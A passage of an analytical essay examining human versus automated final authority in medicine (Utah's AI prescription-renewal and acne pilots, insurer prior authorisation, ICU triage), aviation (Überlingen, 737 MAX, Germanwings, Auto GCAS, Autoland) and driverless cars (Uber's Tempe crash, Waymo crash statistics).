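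1. It verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. It checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that the patient should have had.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

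The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. Some need more care, such as the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose. Controlled substances are excluded, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out all injectables. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists drugs for pain management and attention deficit disorder as excluded too, but the original list includes some pain drugs, namely ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate.

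Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every decision before the renewal goes out. For the next 1,000, a physician checks afterwards, when the patient may already have the drug. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. A pharmacist can still refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, and once physicians no longer check renewals in advance, the pharmacist is the only professional who can stop one before the patient takes the drug.

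Becker's describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, rather than 250 patients in total. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The original list has at least nine classes, so 250 prescriptions per class would average about twelve per drug. Neither number would reliably reveal a rare danger. If the software seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance among the first 1,250.

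### Results in Utah so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Only doubtful renewals got this second review, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

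The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected. Like the rescuer with a semi-automatic defibrillator, they had no independent information to check the machine against. They could catch a bad inference from a patient's answers but would have struggled to catch a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention.

The software declined to renew prescriptions in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought it overcautious in 31% of these. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay but remove some of the caution that produced the good agreement rate.

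Later figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these 13 cases without knowing how many renewals were reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

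No patient is known to have suffered serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rated the disagreements between software and physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. It acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic argues that automated renewals help because patients who run out of pills often stop taking them. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from JAMA Health Forum, identifies provider shortages and cost as real barriers. The agreement does not provide for comparing patients' health after automated and ordinary renewals, which would be necessary to test Doctronic's argument.

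### What the doctors object to

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in writing to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. Several members thought renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient amounted to practising medicine without a licence. The chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". Perrone (2026) found in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people overseeing the programme were all AI specialists and none was a doctor.

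The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That review addressed the immediate worry, but the pilot is meant to phase it out. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

A more specific objection is that the software may lack relevant medical information. Smith told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their condition has often changed. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires periodic blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Patients are asked whether they have had the tests, but they may not know the results, and the system's rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not receive.

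When considering whether to require access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) noted that doctors in ordinary practice also often renew prescriptions without an appointment. The comparison is fair, although a family doctor's office usually has at least its own notes. Slides from the State of Utah later listed improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot, so the objection had some effect.

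Responsibility is less clear than with IDx-DR. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But Nonalgorithmic, citing the JAMA researchers, reports that the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Each renewal also names as prescriber a physician who did not make the decision. The state has agreed not to discipline that physician for relying on the AI, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

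### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed software to start treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that scans a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, prescriptions for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a physician the board chooses will oversee the reviews.

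The app both diagnoses and prescribes, but delegating to it is arguably safer than delegating some of Doctronic's renewals. The most likely side effects of its prescriptions are redness and peeling, whereas mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Whether a system only renews prescriptions is therefore a poor measure of its risk. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots from the same announcement. One renews long-term medicines for stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts, and the other plans pelvic floor exercises.

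Federal law is another obstacle, because it also limits prescribing to licensed practitioners and Utah suspended only state provisions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so the pilots depend on the agency's restraint.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill from Representative David Schweikert, would remove the obstacle by letting an AI system qualify as a prescribing practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill is stricter than Utah's arrangement in one respect, since a state could not act without the FDA. A similar bill from 2023 died without a vote. The House sent the new one to its Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

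### Refusing to pay for treatment

American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree that a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software they use to decide. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law still lets insurers approve requests automatically.

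Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Nebraska prohibits AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial, so software may recommend one if a person also considers the case. Texas goes further and prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision even in part.

These laws treat approval and refusal differently because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment, and the insurer profits from it unless someone objects. According to KFF, a health policy research group, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal the least justified denials, so the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower. But when nobody challenges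 a wrong refusal, the insurer also gets no evidence of its mistake.

Requiring a human decision does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims whose diagnosis did not match the insurer's list for the procedure, and doctors rejected them in groups. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a simple way to speed up payment. If the account is right, the doctors' role resembled that of the officers who reportedly approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds each. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for review, so its effect depends on whether inspectors look at how reviewers work.

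Medicare is now testing a similar division of labour. *ProPublica Wants to Hear About Your Prior Authorization Denial*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes WISeR, a programme that brings prior authorisation for certain services into traditional Medicare in several states and has private technology companies do the reviews. Medicare officials have promised that licensed clinicians will make every refusal. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to hire clinicians who refuse quickly.

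Utah's pilot refers the software's refusals to a physician and will eventually let most approvals through without a physician seeing them, as an insurer would. Automating approval is harder to defend in prescribing, where a wrong approval can injure the patient. The insurance rule protects patients from a company that gains by refusing, whereas Doctronic earns its money by selling renewals. A prescribing rule should therefore scrutinise approvals at least as closely as refusals, especially for drugs that need monitoring.

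### Life support and the last bed

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out implantable cardioverter-defibrillators, which shock the heart without waiting for a person's approval. The requirement makes more sense for withdrawing life support or choosing who gets a scarce bed, because even a perfect forecast would not determine the right choice.

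An intensive care team can use a forecast to estimate how likely a patient is to survive and with what disabilities. The patient, or relatives who know what the patient wanted, should decide whether that life would be acceptable. In 2015 the American Thoracic Society and four other critical care bodies recommended calling a treatment "futile" only if it cannot achieve its physical aim. They called other disputed treatments "potentially inappropriate" because the disagreement is usually about values. For these cases, they proposed second opinions, review by a hospital committee and a chance to appeal.

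The forecast may also be less accurate than it looks. When doctors withdraw support because they expect a patient to die, the patient usually dies, and the records appear to confirm the expectation. In 2001, Becker and colleagues described this problem in patients with brain haemorrhage. Software trained on such records would learn the doctors' past decisions along with the course of the disease.

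An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) can classify a heart rhythm correctly and still deliver a shock it shouldn't. Goldstein and colleagues (2004) interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with an ICD and learned that eight of the patients had received shocks in the last minutes of life. The devices may have classified the rhythms correctly, but they had no information about whether the patients still wanted treatment. The Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 guidance gives patients the same right to have an ICD switched off as to refuse any other treatment.

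When beds are scarce, the rule for comparing patients depends on value judgments. Suppose one intensive care bed is left. Patient A, who could expect to live 50 more years, has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and 60% without it. Patient B, who could expect to live 12 more years, has a 40% chance with the bed and 5% without it.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
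| Best chance of survival with the bed | 80% | 40% | A |
| Greatest danger without the bed | 40% die | 95% die | B |
| Largest gain in survival | 20 points | 35 points | B |
| Most expected years gained | 10 years | 4.2 years | A |

The AMA's ethics code allows hospitals to consider urgency and the likelihood and duration of benefit, but not a patient's social worth. In this example, the permitted criteria favour different patients. A programmer who chooses one criterion has made the decision for every patient the software later compares.

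Transplant medicine already uses computers to rank patients under a public rule. Since 2002 the American system has ranked most adults waiting for a liver mainly by a score that uses blood tests to estimate their risk of dying within three months. The transplant network chose to put the sickest first, and surgeons can still decline an organ for a particular patient. The formula underestimated the risk for women, partly because one of its blood tests depends on muscle mass, and the network corrected it in 2023. The network could find the error because the formula was published and could be checked against years of national records. A hospital that wrote its own bed-allocation software during an epidemic would have no published formula and no such records to check it against.

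## Aircraft, where pilots and automation can overrule each other

Medical regulators usually settle in advance whether a machine or a person makes a given decision. In an aircraft, pilots and computers work the same controls at the same time, so someone must also settle which of them prevails when they disagree. Aviation has never given either side final authority in all cases. Which side has it depends on the situation and can change several times in one flight.

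| Situation | Who has the last word | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two airliners are about to collide | The collision-avoidance system, over the air traffic controller | A crew obeys the controller instead, as at Überlingen |
| Software pushes an airliner's nose down | The pilots, if they find the right switches | The pilots do not understand the fault, as in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
| One pilot is alone behind a locked cockpit door | That pilot | The pilot intends to crash, as at Germanwings |
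| A fighter is seconds from hitting the ground | The aircraft, briefly | A needless pull-up disrupts a mission or endangers the pilot |
| Nobody on board seems able to fly | Emergency autoland, unless a pilot takes over | It takes over from pilots who are fit to fly, as in Colorado in 2025 |

### Überlingen: two orders, each of which might have worked

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reports that one Swiss controller was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a second screen and radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines. German controllers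 in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone him eleven times.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground:

1. The computer on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of others nearby and calculates their distance, bearing, altitude and speed of approach.
2. Every second, it recalculates the time left until they are closest.
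3. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds are left, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft.
4. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate by radio, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its advisory was to descend. The controller had already told the Tupolev to descend.

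| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew keep descending | TCAS: "descend"; the captain complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report the descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
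| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A co-pilot sitting behind the Tupolev's captain had twice pointed out that the system said "climb". The first time, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Resolution advisories are safe only as a coordinated pair. The Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. The controller's order for the Tupolev to descend made that assumption false, but he did not know this because no automatic link sent the advisories to his screen. If both crews had followed TCAS at the standard 1,500 feet a minute for the last 30 seconds, they would have passed about 1,500 feet apart. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The controller's order was late, but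 it would probably have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing to descend.

The rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev crew should follow TCAS or the controller. Their manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but it also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules of flight, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The investigators thought this was a mistake because pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. In October 2002 they recommended that pilots follow the advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to *Überlingen*, an article on the website of the aviation company MiGFlug, ICAO gave the advisories precedence in November 2003.

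TCAS also had a flaw. It can reverse its advisories when a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but the version on board did so only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same height. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the advisories in time to prevent the collision, provided the Boeing's crew had complied.

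The rule gives the machine priority over the controller for less than a minute and only for vertical avoidance. The crew return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. Crews do not always follow the rule. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces Swiss findings on a 2011 incident near Bern, in which two aircraft came within 50 vertical feet of each other after one crew abandoned the TCAS advisory and followed the controller.

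### The 737 MAX: a power to override that pilots could not use

Unlike the pilots at Überlingen, who should have followed the automated system, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX needed to override one. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

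On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was wrong by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. MCAS first activated about five minutes into the flight and did so 26 times in all, according to AirInsight, an aviation analysis site. Each time the captain raised the nose with switches on his control column, MCAS paused, then pushed it down again. He eventually handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

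The pilots could have stopped this with two switches between their seats that cut the electrical supply to the tail motor. The previous evening's crew had used them when the same aircraft malfunctioned, and landed safely. But they did not report the fault fully, so the next pilots did not know about it. The next pilots did not know about MCAS either. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the Indonesian inquiry, who said that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS".

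Following guidance from the US regulator, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a change within three seconds. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that this assumption was wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew also had to handle several other alerts and many radio calls. They had the power to intervene, but lacked the understanding and time that meaningful human control also requires.

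Some pilots blame the crew more. The training site Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* says the emergency looks like a simple runaway of the tail motor, which pilots train to switch off, and that the crew apparently did not try to. The previous evening's flight partly supports this criticism. But a classic runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the captain corrected it, which made the fault harder to recognise. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators made 89 findings, covering maintenance, training and certification as well as design, and named no single cause.

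The second crash weakens the criticism further. After Lion Air, Boeing reminded airlines about the two switches. When a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew used them. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the motor that the pilots needed to undo what the software had done. The engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from turning it back with the hand wheel. The recorded data indicate that they restored the electrical supply, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

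Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before the US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each event, and never to push so hard that pilots couldn't counter it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also had to train for the fault. Most of these changes limited what MCAS could do, which is sounder than counting on a surprised crew to diagnose a fault within seconds.

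### Germanwings: a pilot who meant to crash

Giving pilots final authority over automation protects passengers from faulty software but leaves them vulnerable to a dangerous pilot. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the French investigators' report, states that less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the altitude selected on the autopilot to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The aircraft descended for ten minutes and hit a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

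The automation followed the commands of the person at the controls. A terrain warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but it could not change the flight path, and the autopilot stayed engaged until the impact. Controllers called repeatedly but got no answer. The captain could not get back into the cockpit because the door was built to keep out hijackers, and the person inside could refuse a request to open it. The designers had let whoever was in the cockpit make the final decision about entry because they expected the attacker to be in the cabin.

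BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) shows that the co-pilot had made similar altitude selections on the previous flight that morning, when they had no effect on the aircraft's path. Software that could detect an absurd altitude might therefore have raised an alarm on both flights. But an alarm would have helped only if someone could respond to it, and on the second flight the only person who could was the co-pilot, who was causing the danger.

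The investigators concentrated on the co-pilot's fitness to fly. Doctors had treated him for months for a serious mental illness, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but none told the authorities. He probably feared losing his licence. The investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and more support for pilots who lose their income. European regulators briefly recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then let airlines decide. A second person makes a deliberate crash harder, although a flight attendant might not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting in time.

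Letting controllers on the ground take over an aircraft would address the same danger, but it would create a remote control system that a hacker could take over. It would also leave the decision to people who often cannot tell whether a pilot means to crash the aircraft or has a broken radio.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

An automatic system in US Air Force fighters can take control to avoid hitting the ground, which the Germanwings terrain warning could not do. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate on a target until they are too low to recover. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. A former pilot recalls on Fighter Sweep that an older system could only warn the pilot, and that its warnings were often late and sometimes false.

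The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in F-16s in September 2014, flies the escape itself. Air Combat Command describes the sequence:

1. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at five times the force of gravity.
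4. It then returns control to the pilot.

*Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) describes video of a student who blacked out in a turn of up to 8.4 times the force of gravity. His aircraft went into a steep dive, and the system pulled it out.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked preventing crashes below two other requirements. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists all three in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Do no harm* means the system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. *Do not interfere* means the pilot can still fly low, attack targets and fly in close formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above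 recovering the aircraft.

This counterintuitive order makes sense because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking the controls, and it could then save nobody. The system therefore waits until almost any conscious pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. In its first rescue, of a pilot in a steep strafing attack, it acted "at the very last possible second", as its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Waiting so long must leave some dives beyond recovery, a loss the designers accepted so that pilots would keep the system switched on.

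On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory's page gives 11 and 12, but neither page is dated, so one may be older. These results are strong because nearly every rescue can be checked against flight data showing that the aircraft was diving at the ground and nobody was pulling up. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is a projection by the organisation that developed the system.

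An airliner with a similar system might have pulled up over the Alps. But Auto GCAS is designed for pilots who want to live, and they can override it or turn it off. Designers cannot fully protect passengers from both a murderous pilot and a faulty system, because stopping the pilot would require removing that option. A crew with a faulty terrain map or position signal would then have to struggle against a system they could not switch off, as the 737 MAX crews in effect did.

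### Flying with one pilot

Airlines have a financial interest in smaller crews. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole way.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of flying with one pilot at the controls for EASA in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their conclusion was that with current cockpits "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue,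 drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA told AFM.aero that single-pilot flying was "not foreseeable in the next decade".

Nobody has shown one pilot to be as safe as two, but this does not prove that one is more dangerous. A change that would save money by removing an existing safeguard should have to be shown to be as safe before it is allowed. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before the agency reconsiders the prohibition, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide autonomous backups.

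IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation can support two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the accidents give its argument some support. When TCAS first warned the Boeing's crew at Überlingen, the co-pilot had just left his seat for the lavatory. The captain flew the correct manoeuvre alone, but nobody reported it to the controller for 23 seconds, partly because the captain had no help and partly because the frequency was busy. Germanwings shows another risk, that a pilot alone at the controls may crash the aircraft deliberately. Extended minimum-crew operations would leave one pilot at the controls for hours.

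A second pilot is no guarantee, because a cross-check works only if the person in charge listens to it. The Tupolev had four people in the cockpit besides the man in command, and one of them twice raised the correct objection.

### Emergency autoland in Colorado

Small aircraft often fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, nobody else aboard may be able to take over. Garmin's Autoland is designed for this emergency. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate automatically. It then selects an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops the engines.

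Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet after the aircraft left Aspen, and the system activated itself. At that altitude, people without oxygen can become too confused to fly within minutes, so it would have been risky for the system to wait for proof that the pilots had collapsed. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They could have disengaged the system but chose to let it fly because the conditions were complex. It landed them safely at an airport near Denver.

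The landing is good evidence that the system can fly a real approach, but it did not test the system with nobody able to intervene. Automated radio calls also falsely reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated the error in its headline. Controllers gave the aircraft priority, so the false message did no harm this time, but Überlingen showed how dangerous it can be when a controller is wrong about who is flying an aircraft and what they will do next.

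Autoland's success does little to support single-pilot airliners, because the two have to be compared with different alternatives. For passengers whose only pilot has collapsed, even a mediocre automatic landing is far better than none. An airline that removes a pilot has to show that its automation does as well as a second pilot who is awake and in the next seat.

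## Driverless cars and the human fallback

Several American states have let taxi companies operate cars without a driver, although no regulator has yet let airlines remove the second pilot. These companies first tested their cars with a person in the driving seat, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and the grade determines who must act in an emergency. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and must reach a safe stop on its own if it cannot continue. A company can test a car intended for Level 4 with a person who has the duties of a Level 2 driver,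 as Uber did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

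| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changed this to "other", not moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Changed to "bicycle", not moving | |
| 1.5 | Changed to "other", partly in the car's path; planned to steer round her | |
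| 1.2 | Changed to "bicycle", fully in the path; recognised an emergency and held off braking | |
| 1.0 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Took the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel, even though she was walking steadily across the road. At the braking limits Uber had set, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds. The software had been tracking her for about three seconds before the car came within that distance, so a correct prediction would have been enough to save her.

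Uber had also restricted what the software could do in an emergency. When a collision was imminent, the software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but she got no alert when it began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

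The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Uber's software waited, then left the emergency to a person who was unaware of it. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits, to avoid annoying the pilot, but it then pulls up at full force.

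### The backup driver

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers later said the video was only playing in the background and she was looking at work messages on another phone. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

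The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and experiments on inattentive drivers support that explanation. The NTSB also criticised Uber for failing to guard against such complacency. Other contributing factors included Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road, possibly under the influence of drugs.

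In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected a clear duty. But having a safety driver protected Uber from criminal liability more than it protected the pedestrian, even though Uber had chosen the braking limits, the silent delay and the single operator.

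### The record with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In its own analysis, Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives the main types of crash.

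| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The comparison includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Its human benchmark uses police reports from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human figure. Without that correction, the reduction would still be large, about 74% by rough arithmetic. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities has much snow.

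Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that cause a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance matters more with so few crashes. A standard 95% interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower,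 with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The results for individual crash types are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage data because no other operator publishes enough.

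### What critics dispute

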